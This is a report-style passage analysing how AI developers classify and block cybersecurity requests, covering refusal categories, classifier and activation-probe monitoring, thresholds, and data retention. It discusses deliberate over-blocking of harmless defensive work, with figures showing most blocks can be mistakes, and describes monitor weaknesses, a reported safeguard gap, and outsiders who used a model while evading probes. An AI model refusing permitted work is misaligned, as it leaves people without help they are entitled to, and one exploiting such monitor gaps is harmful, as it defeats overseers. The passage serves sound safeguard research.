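Honest customers may also find flaws that affect other people. If the insurer's codebase includes an open-source library, the scan could reveal a zero-day in the library that also affects every other product using it. The ownership rule limits what the insurer may scan, but doesn't require it to report the flaw to the library's maintainers.

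### The vendor as another party to trust

Selling results through vendors reduces the number of organizations with direct access to the model. If each organization has the failure rate invented for users in the earlier calculation, one in a thousand per year, and 1,000 companies have direct access, the chance of at least one failure in a year is about 63%. If those companies all buy from 20 vendors instead, the chance is about 2%. Vendors are more attractive targets, but even if each were ten times as likely to fail, the chance would be about 18%.

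However, a failure at a vendor could do more damage, since one vendor may hold the findings, and often the source code, of many customers. The outsiders who used Mythos Preview in April reportedly got in through a vendor's environment. Anthropic named six security companies as integrating Opus 4.7, and all but Microsoft were also among OpenAI's partners in June. A break-in at one of those five could affect customers who rely on either company's models.

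Anthropic's rules address part of this risk. Besides passing the usual checks, a vendor must apply separately for each service or product, name a security contact and a company officer who takes responsibility, and accept a special partner agreement. In October, applicants for managed services also had to confirm six security commitments. These rules let Anthropic hold vendors to account, but customers still have to decide whether to trust a vendor with their code.

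Claude Security customers have to let Anthropic read their source code and can't use their own encryption keys. If a company can't accept these terms, it can use a separate plugin that keeps the code in the company's own environment but runs only on the models included in its account. The companies with the most sensitive code may therefore have to settle for a weaker scan.

### Evidence on repairs and misuse

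Anthropic has not published repair figures for Claude Security since the product switched to Mythos. The 2,100 repairs it reported in May came from scans with Opus 4.7. They show that customers act on findings from such a product, but not what the stronger model added.

OpenAI has reported larger numbers for Codex Security, which scanned more than 30,000 codebases between March and June. People marked over 70,000 findings as fixed, and the system automatically classified at least 500,000 more as fixed. The tool was heavily used, but people confirmed only a small share of the repairs. OpenAI did not say how many findings were false or how severe the real ones were.

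More informative figures come from Patch the Planet, OpenAI's program for open-source software. It resembles a managed service, as security researchers use the models and check the findings and patches before maintainers receive them. OpenAI's *Daybreak* product page lists 1,885 issues in 65 projects and 661 patches, of which maintainers accepted 458 (69%). The accepted patches equal about 24% of the issues. By November, maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported to them, many of which no person had checked. The comparison is rough because the projects and counting methods differ, but it suggests that expert review before delivery helps.

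None of these figures measure misuse. To test Anthropic's claim about direct prompting, outsiders would need to know how often customers tried to scan code they didn't own, how often Anthropic caught them, and whether any finding led to an attack. Neither company has published such figures.

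## Which cybersecurity tasks a model should refuse

A developer needs a written definition of what to block when users can ask a model for anything, unlike in a product with a fixed task, where the vendor decides in advance what the model will do. Anthropic published such a definition in July 2026, when it brought Claude Fable 5 back after the June shutdown. It wrote the definition for the model's safety classifiers and warned that the rules might change as it learned from their use.

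### Anthropic's four categories

| Category | Examples | Reason for the category | Does authorization matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malicious software, sabotage of power or water systems | Helps attackers far more than defenders | No |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration tests, writing exploits, security tests of industrial control systems | Professionals do this work daily, but it imitates an attack | Yes |
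| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly reachable systems, finding flaws that other models can find, testing encryption protocols | Mostly serves defense | Sometimes |
| Benign use | Fixing known flaws, analyzing logs, taking malicious software apart to see how it works | Little or no chance of abuse | No |

Anthropic prohibits a task if it has little direct benefit for defense, is openly criminal or contributes to very serious harm. A prohibited task may still have an honest use, since Anthropic accepts that every security skill can help both attackers and defenders. Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays, clearly belongs in this category because a criminal could use a new sample the same day and a defender would learn little from it.

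High-risk dual use covers the work of penetration testers, who break into systems, gain more privileges and move on to other machines, just as intruders do. Anthropic distinguishes testers from intruders by who is doing the work and under what authorization. Low-risk tasks serve defense more often than attack, so Anthropic expects to allow many of them, though the decision can still depend on context.

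The categories depend more on what the user wants to do than on the topic. Writing or debugging malicious software is prohibited, but reverse-engineering it is benign. Sabotaging a water plant is prohibited, but testing the security of its control system is high-risk dual use. A filter that looked only for words such as "malware" could not apply this policy.

In July, Anthropic chose to block prohibited and high-risk tasks on Fable 5. It expected to keep blocking the high-risk ones "until we have better controls to limit access to known good actors". The Cyber Verification Program already provided such controls for Opus and Sonnet, but prohibited tasks stayed blocked even for verified defenders, according to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*.

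Anthropic also blocks many low-risk requests and some benign ones as a safety margin. A user can therefore be blocked without having broken a rule, as Anthropic's *Usage Policy* acknowledges.

### The high-uplift test for finding flaws

Finding vulnerabilities is the hardest task to classify, and Anthropic splits it between the two dual-use categories. Fable 5 is allowed to find flaws that other widely available models can also find. Anthropic calls the search for flaws those models can't find "high-uplift vulnerability finding" and tries to block it.

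The test compares what an attacker could do with and without Fable. If a criminal can find the flaw with another model, blocking Fable barely slows the criminal and keeps honest programmers from fixing the flaw. If no other model can find it, Fable would give the criminal a new ability. Anthropic also cites the security community's long-held view that finding flaws and disclosing them responsibly helps defenders more than attackers. That view supports allowing a search only if the finder tells the people who can fix the flaw, and Anthropic can't be sure that a Fable user will.

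Let *F* be the set of flaws that Fable can find and *W* the set that other widely available models can find. Anthropic wants to block

*F* \ *W*,

the flaws in *F* that are not in *W*. When a rival releases a better model, *W* grows and Anthropic has less to block. When Anthropic improves its own model, *F* grows and it has more to block.

Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software, became public in December 2021. In a hypothetical example from Anthropic, a model that found the flaw that month, assuming no other tool could, would have helped an attacker greatly. The same output today would add nothing, because every scanner detects the flaw. Anthropic uses this example to explain how it rates failures of its safeguards, but the reasoning also applies to what it blocks.

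The release of Kimi K3.1 Pro probably changed which tasks a model should refuse in practice. In AISI's tests, this downloadable model matched Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 without the cybersecurity blocks, so some of the searches for software flaws that Anthropic had reason to block in July may no longer count as high-uplift. But AISI tested attacks on simulated networks, and a model that matches Mythos 5 on those may not find the same flaws in source code.

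Under this test, the least cautious developer influences what every other developer allows. Once one company releases a model that finds a certain kind of flaw for anybody, the others have a reason to stop blocking requests to find such flaws. Lifting the block makes sense if attackers can use the other model, because continued blocking would mainly hurt defenders. It makes less sense if the other model is expensive or takes expertise to run, since Fable would still make the attacker's work easier.

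Anthropic is also inconsistent about how many other models must be able to find a flaw before it stops counting as high-uplift. It defines high-uplift flaws as those that other widely available models can't easily find, but elsewhere it describes the danger as Fable finding flaws that no other model can. It calls Fable's help beneficial when many models can find the flaw. A flaw that one other widely available model can find with difficulty could therefore count as high-uplift under the definition, but not if the danger is limited to flaws that only Fable can find.

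The test does not cover exploits. Anthropic blocks Fable from generating them automatically, because attackers can sometimes build exploits from public reports and patches. If blocks should depend on uplift, this one should also loosen as open-weight models learn to write exploits, as GLM-5.3 did from Firefox fixes. But Anthropic has some reason to be stricter about exploits, because a programmer can usually start a repair without one.

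### Why the test is hard to apply in advance

When a programmer asks Fable to check code for security flaws, neither the programmer nor Anthropic knows what the search will find. It could turn up a beginner's mistake or a flaw that experts have missed for decades, and a classifier can't predict which from the request alone.

Anthropic could let the model search and judge the result before showing it to the user. But then it would need to know whether other models could have found the same flaw. Running them on the same code gives only a partial answer, because luck plays a large part in these searches. If a rival model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a flaw in each run, the chance that *n* independent runs all miss it is

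0.999<sup>*n*</sup>.

That is 99% for 10 runs and still 37% for 1,000. A developer could wrongly conclude that the rival can't find the flaw, and a patient attacker could then find it. Anthropic's thousand runs on OpenBSD showed that such a search need not be very expensive. It is also unclear whether a flaw that takes a thousand runs to find is "easily found".

The classifiers therefore need some substitute for the test. Anthropic mentions complexity, and tries to stop its models from finding very complex flaws that usually only top experts can identify. But a flaw can be hard to find without being complex. The old OpenBSD flaw, for example, was hard to find, but a small check fixed it.

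The test also withholds some of the findings that defenders most need, because the software's owner is unlikely to learn of these flaws otherwise. Delaying these findings is harmless only until attackers get a comparable model. Blocking high-uplift searches is therefore much easier to justify if owners can still get the findings another way, such as through a verified account or a Claude Security scan.

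### One request from three users

A company may want to know whether attackers could exploit a known flaw in its own server. Testing this usually requires an exploit, so a request for help with the test falls under high-risk dual use. OpenAI published a similar example in May, using a publicly known flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites.

When a user asked the standard version of GPT-5.5 for a demonstration exploit, the request was flagged or declined. The model offered safer help, such as checking which version was installed or writing rules to detect attacks. When a verified defender made the same request, GPT-5.5 provided a working exploit and a vulnerable practice server to run it on. It then declined to try the exploit on a live website and offered to check systems the defender owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the model for approved red teams, built a tool for testing the live website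 and tried it successfully on the practice server.

Both users in each pair sent the same request, which didn't mention who owned the server. The users differed in the access OpenAI had given them. Relying on access is sensible because anyone can type that they have permission. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) forbids harmful or unauthorized attacks "even if framed as testing, research, or automation". In April, OpenAI had explained that risk also depends on the user, the evidence that they are trustworthy and their level of access.

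Anthropic's rules lead to similar answers. Fable 5 should not write the exploit for an anonymous user, but it may help patch the server. Anthropic lets a user with Defense Access check whether a suspected flaw is real, and lets a team with Red Team Access develop the exploit.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how much difference verification makes. Switching GPT-5.6 Sol from standard safeguards to Daybreak Blue raised its completion rate from 5% to 90% on requests for a proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates that a flaw is exploitable. On red-team tasks, the rate rose from 8% to 66%.

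Blue is therefore more useful for exploit work than one would expect from OpenAI's August test of advanced attack requests, in which Astra with Blue access completed only 3.5% of the requests. Blue lets a defender show that a flaw is dangerous but gives little help with a more elaborate attack.

Context can also lead a model to refuse more requests. OpenAI trained Astra with a stricter setting for accounts it considers higher risk, which makes the model refuse most of the dual-use requests it would normally answer. A suspicious account may therefore get less help than a new account that looks anonymous.

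A developer can trust an account holder without knowing whether the owner of a particular server has agreed to a test. An approved red team could enter the address of a server it has no permission to test, by mistake or on purpose. OpenAI forbids dual-use work "in excess of granted authorization", which covers this case, but the company can't detect violations from the rule alone. In May, OpenAI acknowledged that wider access would require more confidence about which systems users target and whether they have permission.

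### Where OpenAI draws the line

OpenAI's February system card divides risky cybersecurity work into low-risk dual use, high-risk dual use and harmful actions. Low-risk requests have a legitimate or educational purpose but could plausibly support an attack. High-risk requests include complex exploitation, vulnerability research by AI agents and large-scale scanning. Harmful actions are unauthorized or destructive acts against other people's systems, such as stealing data or running malicious software.

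OpenAI's definition of harm thus depends partly on whether the activity is authorized, whereas Anthropic mostly lists forbidden techniques. The difference is smaller in practice, because OpenAI also restricts approved users. When it launched trusted access, it still prohibited data exfiltration (copying data out of a system), creating or deploying malicious software, and destructive testing.

OpenAI judges vulnerability research by its scale instead of its uplift. For users outside its trusted access program, it restricts Astra from "scaled agentic vulnerability research" (large searches by AI agents) and from developing exploits that combine several flaws. A scale test is easier to apply than Anthropic's test, because OpenAI can see the size of a search while it is running and doesn't need to know what rival models can find. But scale is a poor guide to danger, because a single cheap run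 found the OpenBSD flaw and a company checking all its own code may need thousands of harmless runs.

OpenAI has tightened its rule as its models have improved. In February, logged-in users could use GPT-5.3-Codex for high-risk work by default, subject to monitoring, and had to verify their identity only if they did such work often. By September, OpenAI was restricting large searches on Astra for everyone outside the program.

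OpenAI also argues that serious cyber risk is best judged across a whole operation, since individually harmless steps can add up to an attack. Anthropic's categories describe single activities, which makes them easier for users to understand. Judging a whole operation requires a record of the user's earlier actions, and an honest user may find it hard to predict when ordinary work will start to look suspicious.

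### Disputed placements

Experts who use the same categories can still disagree about where a request belongs. OpenAI admits that training its reviewers reduces these disagreements but does not eliminate them. The companies also put some of the same tasks in different categories.

| Task | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Analyzing malicious software | Benign | Listed as a use for Daybreak Blue in November |
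| Scanning public systems | Low-risk dual use | High-risk dual use at large scale |
| Stealing login details, or keeping access after a break-in | High-risk dual use | Blocked for verified GPT-5.5 users in May |
| Evading detection | Prohibited | Investigating it was a trusted-access use in February, but "stealth" was blocked for verified GPT-5.5 users in May |

Anthropic and OpenAI disagree less about malware analysis than they appear to. Anthropic calls it benign but later listed it among the tasks that Defense Access unlocks, probably because its safety margin had been blocking some of it. OpenAI lists malware analysis under both defensive operations and authorized offensive testing, which shows that a task's name is little help in deciding whether a model should refuse it.

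Whether OpenAI's models will help with stealing login details depends on the access tier. OpenAI classed credential theft as a harmful action in February. But in August, it showed GPT-5.6-Cyber agreeing to write a tool that accesses protected browser data on a Mac, while Sol refused even with Blue access. A red team may need such a tool to show a client what an intruder could steal. A criminal could also use it on a victim, so preventing misuse depends on OpenAI having approved the right people.

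Defense evasion, which means hiding an attack from antivirus programs and other monitoring, is the most debatable item on Anthropic's prohibited list. Anthropic admits that defenders regularly practice it. A red team that sets off an alarm at every step can't find out whether its client would notice a careful intruder. Anthropic prohibits evasion anyway, because it can do great harm and is common in real attacks. But its help page for Opus and Sonnet describes prohibited tasks as "almost always used maliciously", which fits ransomware much better than defense evasion.

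OpenAI's two positions on evasion may be compatible. It may have let trusted users study how attackers avoid detection while refusing to help them avoid detection on a real system. A red team needs to do both, so it would still have needed the more permissive model.

One argument for Anthropic's stricter rule is that AI models still find evasion difficult. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, found that Astra's average success rate was 100% on challenges in vulnerability research and network attacks, but only 52% on evasion. GPT-5.3-Codex had scored 53% on evasion in February, though the two sets of challenges may have differed. If attackers still have to do much of the evasion themselves, refusing to help them gives defenders a better chance of catching them. But the same results suggest that a model would help attackers less with evasion than with writing exploits,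 which Anthropic lets approved teams do.

Anthropic may have since relaxed the ban for these teams. Red Team Access covers imitating attackers, and doing that realistically usually includes avoiding detection. The uses still forbidden in every tier, such as extortion, are much harder to justify as part of a security test.

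## How dangerous requests and outputs are detected and blocked

Anthropic uses several safeguards to enforce its rules on Claude Fable 5 because it expects each to fail sometimes, an approach that its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls "defense in depth". The company trained the model to decline some requests, runs classifiers on conversations as they happen, and looks for patterns of misuse afterwards. In the month before the June 2026 launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem by moving staff from other teams.

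### One request through Claude Fable 5

If someone without special access asks Fable 5 in the Claude app to write a working exploit for a known browser flaw, Anthropic wants the model to refuse. Anthropic classes this kind of request as high-risk dual use.

The model may decline a dangerous request by itself, because Anthropic trains its models to do so, but this training does not always work. When Anthropic tested the underlying model without other safeguards on single harmful messages covering 16 policy areas, about 97% of its responses were harmless. Someone who keeps trying over a long conversation might get harmful responses more often.

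A probe also checks everything that users send to Fable. It is a very small classifier that reads the model's internal activity instead of the text. If the probe flags an exchange, a second classifier, which is a separate language model trained for the purpose, checks it too. The results of both determine whether to block the exchange. The classifiers also check what Fable writes, so they can stop a conversation that begins innocently and becomes dangerous later.

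Anthropic measured how often this happens on ExploitBench, a set of exploit-writing tasks based on 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. The classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts (99.3%), after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300, so a long task may run for a while before the classifiers react. Anthropic also reported that Fable made no progress on cybersecurity tests run with blocking switched on, so the early turns may have gone mostly into preparation, such as reading code. These tests did not include attempts to evade the safeguards.

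When the classifiers block Fable from answering, the app sends the request to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user which model replied. This is called fallback. If the block was a mistake, the user still gets a competent answer. But Anthropic also blocks prohibited and high-risk tasks on its Opus models in real time, so someone seeking an exploit will probably be refused again.

Opus 4.8 is also much worse at writing exploits. In a test on Firefox flaws, it produced a full working exploit in 8.8% of attempts, compared with 88.4% for Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 without the cybersecurity blocks. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 helps with cyberattacks no more than Opus 4.8 does. That holds only when the classifiers catch the request, since a request they miss goes to the stronger model.

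Fallback works differently for software that uses Fable through the API. According to Anthropic (2026), the API by default blocks a flagged request and returns the reason, including a category such as cybersecurity. The developer can program the software to try another model or can turn on automatic fallback. This default keeps a program from switching to a weaker model without its developer's knowledge.

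One of Fable's safeguards, meant to stop people from using the model to develop rival frontier AI systems, at first gave users no notice. After criticism, Anthropic made it visible and told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff". The same tradeoff exists in cybersecurity, where a hidden block gives attackers less information about what triggers it, but an honest user gets a worse answer without learning why and cannot report the mistake.

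### One model with two settings

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same parameters. The classifiers run alongside the model and can read its internal activity without changing it, so Anthropic can switch the cybersecurity classifiers off for an approved defender and leave them on for everyone else.

This arrangement saves Anthropic from training two models and lets it change a safeguard quickly. After Amazon researchers reported a gap in Fable's safeguards in June, Anthropic trained a new classifier within about two weeks, without retraining Fable.

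The classifiers leave Fable with all the hacking skill of Mythos, so anyone who stole its parameters could use that skill without being blocked. Moonshot could not attach classifiers to Kimi K3.1 Pro because anyone can download the model. It tried to remove the hacking skill instead, but most of the skill remained.

Because Fable and Mythos share parameters, Anthropic is also limited in how strictly it can train the model to refuse. Approved defenders need Mythos for writing exploits, and training Fable to refuse this work would make Mythos refuse it too. The classifiers therefore probably do most of the blocking of high-risk dual-use work on Fable.

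### Why classifiers must be cheap and fast

A classifier that screens every conversation adds to the cost of every answer, including the vast majority that have nothing to do with hacking. It must also keep up with the model, which sends its answer to the user a few words at a time. If the classifier is slow, the user either has to wait or may receive dangerous text before the classifier can block it.

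Anthropic modeled Fable's safeguards on a system it had developed to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version used one classifier to check the user's request and another to check the model's answer. The developers generated training examples from a "constitution", a document setting out what the model may and may not discuss. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that the system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. Running the model with the classifiers also took 23.7% more computing power than running it alone, a large expense for a company with millions of users.

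Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, made the system more accurate and reduced the compute it needs. Because an answer can look harmless when read without the question, they built an exchange classifier that judges the two together. In their tests, it left fewer than half as many serious gaps per attempted attack, but on its own it used about 50% more compute than the earlier pair of classifiers.

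They recovered the cost by screening in two stages. A small classifier checks everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a larger, more accurate one. The small one can afford many false alarms, because its alarms lead to a second check and not to a refusal. If the small classifier costs *c*<sub>1</sub> per exchange, the large one costs *c*<sub>2</sub>, and a share *e* of exchanges goes on to the second stage, the average cost is

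*c*<sub>1</sub> + *e* × *c*<sub>2</sub>.

In their system, the small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one, and about 10% of traffic reached the second stage. Average compute was therefore about 0.43 *c*<sub>2</sub>, less than half of what the large classifier would use on all traffic. The first stage accounted for 77% of that average, so the best way to save more was to reduce the compute used there. The last version replaced the small classifier with a probe.

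| Version | How it screens | Computing cost | Refusals or flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 system | One classifier for requests, one for answers | 23.7% on top of the model | 0.38 points more refusals on real conversations |
| Exchange classifier | One classifier judges the answer together with the request | About 50% more than the earlier pair | Set to 0.1% on a public collection of chats |
| Two stages | A small classifier passes about 10% of traffic to a large one | 5.4 times cheaper than the exchange classifier | Large classifier set to 0.1% on the same collection |
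| Two stages with a probe | A probe screens everything, then a probe and a classifier judge together | Over 40 times cheaper than the exchange classifier | 0.05% on real traffic |

If the exchange classifier cost one and a half times the 2025 overhead, it added about 36% to the cost of running the model. The final version, at a fortieth of that, would add about 0.9%. This estimate is crude because the versions protected different models, but it explains how a company can afford to screen everything.

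Cunningham and colleagues obtained the 0.05% by running the final system on real traffic without letting it block anything. The figure includes correct flags as well as mistakes. It also covers a subject that few people ask about in their ordinary work, whereas programmers deal with software flaws every day. Anthropic's early data showed Fable 5's classifiers triggering in under 5% of sessions. That is up to a hundred times as high, but the two rates are not directly comparable, because a session can contain many exchanges and Fable 5's figure also includes blocks on biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities.

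To train the cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic collected exchanges that broke its rules and added variations resembling the evasion attempts it was most worried about. It then repeatedly attacked the classifiers with automated systems and added those attacks to the training data. It gave extra weight to long tasks where the model acts as an agent, because it considers these the main route to widespread abuse.

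### How a probe works

A language model turns each token into long lists of numbers, called activations, which it uses to choose the next one. Activations carry information about what the text means, and a probe learns which patterns in them go with dangerous exchanges. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. At token *t* it gives the probability of harm as

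*p*<sub>*t*</sub> = σ(*w* · *a*<sub>*t*</sub> + *b*),

where *a*<sub>*t*</sub> is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights, *b* a constant, and σ a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds only this one sum.

Training a probe is difficult because people or other models label a whole exchange as harmful or harmless, but the probe has to score the exchange at every token, and a harmful answer usually opens with harmless words. Cunningham and colleagues therefore focused the training on the tokens that matter most, so that the probe could score the opening as harmless and still detect harm later. They also averaged its scores over a run of neighboring tokens, because otherwise one odd word could cause an entire conversation to be flagged.

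Their probes did about as well as small separate classifiers on a fixed set of attacks, with almost no extra computation. The probes and classifiers made different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone. This is a reason to keep the probe's score in the final decision, as Anthropic does with Fable, even after the larger classifier has processed the conversation.

Google DeepMind tested probes on cybersecurity, using its model Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that they needed far less compute than a language model used as the monitor, but were unreliable when real use differed from their training. Probes trained on short inputs did poorly on long ones. Training on long inputs made up for this, but took over ten times as much compute. The weakness matters for cybersecurity because an agent working through a large codebase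 produces very long inputs. Anthropic emphasized long tasks in its training data, which should help, but it has not published a comparison of Fable's probe on short and long inputs.

A probe also works only with the model whose activations it was trained on, so a developer needs a new one for each model. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (November 2026) describes a probe that applies one fixed cybersecurity policy to one model. If the policy changes, the probe must be retrained. Its developers hope eventually to let users describe in words the behavior to detect. A language model judge labeled the training data, so the probe may have learned the judge's mistakes. The developers tested misuse directed by users, and it remains unknown how well such probes work against a model that itself tries to avoid detection.

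### Thresholds and the safety margin

A classifier gives each request a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the system blocks the request. A lower threshold stops more harmful requests and more harmless ones. Better training can reduce both kinds of error, but with a given classifier, the developer can block fewer harmless requests only by letting more harmful ones through.

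Anthropic deliberately sets the threshold so low that the classifiers also block requests that are probably harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin. For example, someone might ask Fable to scan publicly reachable servers, a task that is mostly defensive. If the classifier scores this request close to real attacks, Anthropic would rather block it than risk letting the attacks through. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

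The margin also gives some protection when a safeguard fails. A technique that gets a request slightly past the threshold may unblock only requests in the margin, which were unlikely to do harm. Anthropic says the June gap was of this kind. Its new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but flagged more harmless requests during routine programming.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, shows that a developer can change both the threshold for blocking and what it tries to block. Anthropic widened the margin again because the new model was better at hacking. It also now lets Fable 5.1 search source code for flaws for any user, while still blocking searches of compiled programs (software already translated into machine instructions). Anthropic considers searches of compiled programs more typical of attackers, who often have no access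 to the source code. A classifier can also tell the two kinds of search apart from the request, whereas July's rule required a guess about whether other models could find the same flaw.

As a result, Fable 5.1 blocked far less defensive work than Fable 5 had at launch, despite the wider margin. Its classifiers got the maximum score on Anthropic's own set of harmful examples, so that test can no longer measure improvements.

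Anthropic kept sending flagged requests on Fable 5.1 to Opus 4.8 even after releasing Opus 5, probably because Opus 5 is much better at writing exploits. On the Firefox test, Opus 5 produced full exploits in 52.4% of attempts, about six times as often as Opus 4.8. A fallback model should be good enough to satisfy honest users but too weak to help attackers much, and such a model becomes harder to find with each generation.

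Customers have no say in any of these settings. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) points out that businesses depend on a safeguard they do not operate, and that Anthropic decides what risk is acceptable without real public governance. Forrester advises companies to run their own controls for anything they need to detect or prevent.

### Why most blocks can be mistakes

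Even an accurate classifier makes mostly wrong blocks if attackers are rare enough. Let *m* be the share of sessions that are malicious, *d* the share of malicious sessions that the classifier catches, and *f* the share of harmless sessions that it blocks by mistake. The share of blocks that are correct is then

*m* × *d* / (*m* × *d* + (1 − *m*) × *f*).

In a hypothetical example, a model has a million sessions, of which one in 1,000 is malicious. A classifier catches 99% of the malicious sessions and wrongly blocks 2% of the harmless ones.

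| | Sessions | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 1,000 | 990 | 10 |
| Harmless | 999,000 | 19,980 | 979,020 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 20,970 | 979,030 |

Only 990 of the 20,970 blocks, or under 5%, are correct. The classifier does well on both measures, but harmless sessions outnumber malicious ones 999 to 1, so a small error rate on harmless sessions produces most of the blocks.

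The example also shows why a block is weak evidence that a user is an attacker. If the developer closed every blocked account, it would remove about 20 honest users for each attacker. Fallback suits this situation because it reduces the harm from each mistake.

As the safety margin widens, the number of harmless sessions blocked for each additional attacker stopped rises quickly. Suppose the developer lowers the threshold so that the classifier catches 99.9% of malicious sessions and wrongly blocks 4% of harmless ones. The classifier then stops nine more attackers and blocks 19,980 more harmless sessions, or 2,220 for each additional attacker. This could still be worthwhile if one missed session could lead to an attack on a hospital, but it is hardly worthwhile if the attacker could get the same help from a free model.

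Reducing *f* helps much more than raising *d*. Cunningham and colleagues' final system flagged 0.05% of all traffic. If the classifier wrongly blocked only that share of harmless sessions, it would make about 500 mistakes, and two thirds of its blocks would be correct. No company has shown that a cybersecurity classifier can make so few mistakes while still catching nearly all attacks.

Outsiders cannot tell from Anthropic's figure of under 5% of sessions how many of the blocks were correct. They would need to know how many users are malicious, which Anthropic itself can only estimate because it does not see the attackers its safeguards miss.

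### Watching without blocking

Blocking makes even less sense when nearly every user has passed a check. If only one session in 100,000 were malicious and the classifier's error rates stayed the same, about one block in 2,000 would be correct. The actual share would be lower, because security professionals routinely do work that looks like an attack.

Anthropic therefore used a monitor-only mode for the vetted partners in Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic, it used probes to monitor the partners' use of Mythos Preview for signs of misuse but did not block their exchanges. Partners could write exploits without interruption, and Anthropic could investigate suspicious patterns of use.

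Monitoring finds misuse only after the model has helped, and only the kinds of misuse that the probes are trained to detect. The outsiders who used Mythos Preview for two weeks in April reportedly avoided cybersecurity work, so a probe trained to recognize attacks may not have detected them. Catching them would have required other signs, such as an unfamiliar location or unusual working hours.

Anthropic combines the two approaches in the tiers it opened in October. It blocks some tasks and looks for misuse in the work it allows.

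### Harm spread over many requests

A classifier that judges one conversation at a time has no information about what the same person did in others. An operation against a company might include a question about its login system, a script for sorting files and help with an email, none of which needs blocking on its own. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks across several sessions and accounts. It also mentions stolen customer credentials, whose use is hard to notice unless the developer can compare current activity with that customer's normal activity.

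A developer that stores session data can find suspicious patterns across an account's sessions, which it could not do if it deleted each session immediately. Suppose a certain kind of low-risk request appears in one of every 100 ordinary sessions. An account with 50 sessions in a month would normally have it in one of them or none. If it appears in 20, the developer has reason to review the account, even though no single session justified a block.

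On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began keeping all prompts and answers on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, because some misuse may become visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives state espionage and data extortion as examples. The records also help the company study new ways of evading its safeguards and find mistaken blocks.

The rule affected businesses that had negotiated zero data retention. Forrester noted in June that the rule overrode those agreements for Mythos-class models and offered no way to opt out. Nothing changed for people with ordinary subscriptions, because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

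Anthropic will not use the stored records to train models or for any purpose other than safety. By default no employee can read them, but a small group of approved reviewers can gain access, for example when an automated system flags possible harm. Each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. When customers use the models through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Agent Platform, that provider stores their data.

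These terms limit misuse of the data by Anthropic's staff, but they did not help banks or law firms that are not allowed to let an outside company hold their clients' information. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that many regulated businesses could not adopt the models and that Microsoft restricted their use internally.

### Monitoring data that the customer stores

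Anthropic responded in September with a plan for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, developed with more than 100 customers. A business can keep its records in its own cloud storage, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of these records for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyberattacks. They send any warning straight to the customer, whose staff review it. Anthropic charges nothing for this, though customers pay their cloud provider for the storage.

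CX Today's headline overstates the change. The Stack explained that customers still have to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor, but they control where and for how long.

This arrangement works well against a thief who has stolen an employee's login, because the customer is the victim and wants to know. It works much less well if the customer is misusing the model, because the warning goes to the organization under suspicion. The businesses that asked for the system are mostly large and well known, which lowers the risk of misuse by the customer. Anthropic could also find it harder to connect related activity at several companies if each one holds its own records.

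Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases starting in the fall. In the meantime, eligible customers could use Fable with zero data retention for their own internal applications. By November, this exemption included Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. The real-time classifiers still apply to these customers, and Anthropic can withdraw the exemption if someone misuses it. Anthropic says organizations can keep their exemption when they join the verification program for defenders, although the program otherwise requires data retention.

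Anthropic no longer compares sessions for exempt customers, although in June it called this comparison necessary. It presumably judged that these organizations were unlikely to launch attacks themselves. But someone could still use stolen credentials, and the exemption removes the records that would help to detect this.

### How OpenAI's safeguards differ

OpenAI also combines trained refusals with safeguards around the model and account checks. It differs from Anthropic mainly in how it gives trusted users more freedom. Anthropic relaxes the classifiers around a single model, and OpenAI does something similar with Daybreak Blue, but OpenAI also trains separate models, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber, to refuse less.

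In OpenAI's tests of its access tiers, Blue access led GPT-5.6 Sol to complete far more requests for a proof-of-concept exploit, but hardly any more requests for advanced attack work. If Blue changes only the outer safeguards, these results suggest that those safeguards had accounted for nearly all the blocking of proof-of-concept exploits, while the model's own training led it to refuse almost all the advanced attack work.

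Refusals trained into the model still work if the outer classifiers fail. An advanced attack request from a public user of Sol has to get past both the classifiers and the model's own refusals. On Fable 5, a similar request that gets past the classifiers reaches a model that also has to serve users approved to attack their own systems. But OpenAI's approach requires it to train and maintain an extra model for approved users, and that model can be worse at some tasks, as GPT-5.6-Cyber was at finding flaws.

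OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra a stricter setting for high-risk accounts. This concentrates blocking where *m* in the base-rate formula is larger, so a greater share of the blocks should be correct. The benefit depends on how well OpenAI identifies risky accounts. If it misjudges an honest user, that user may lose help with a whole field of work instead of a single request.

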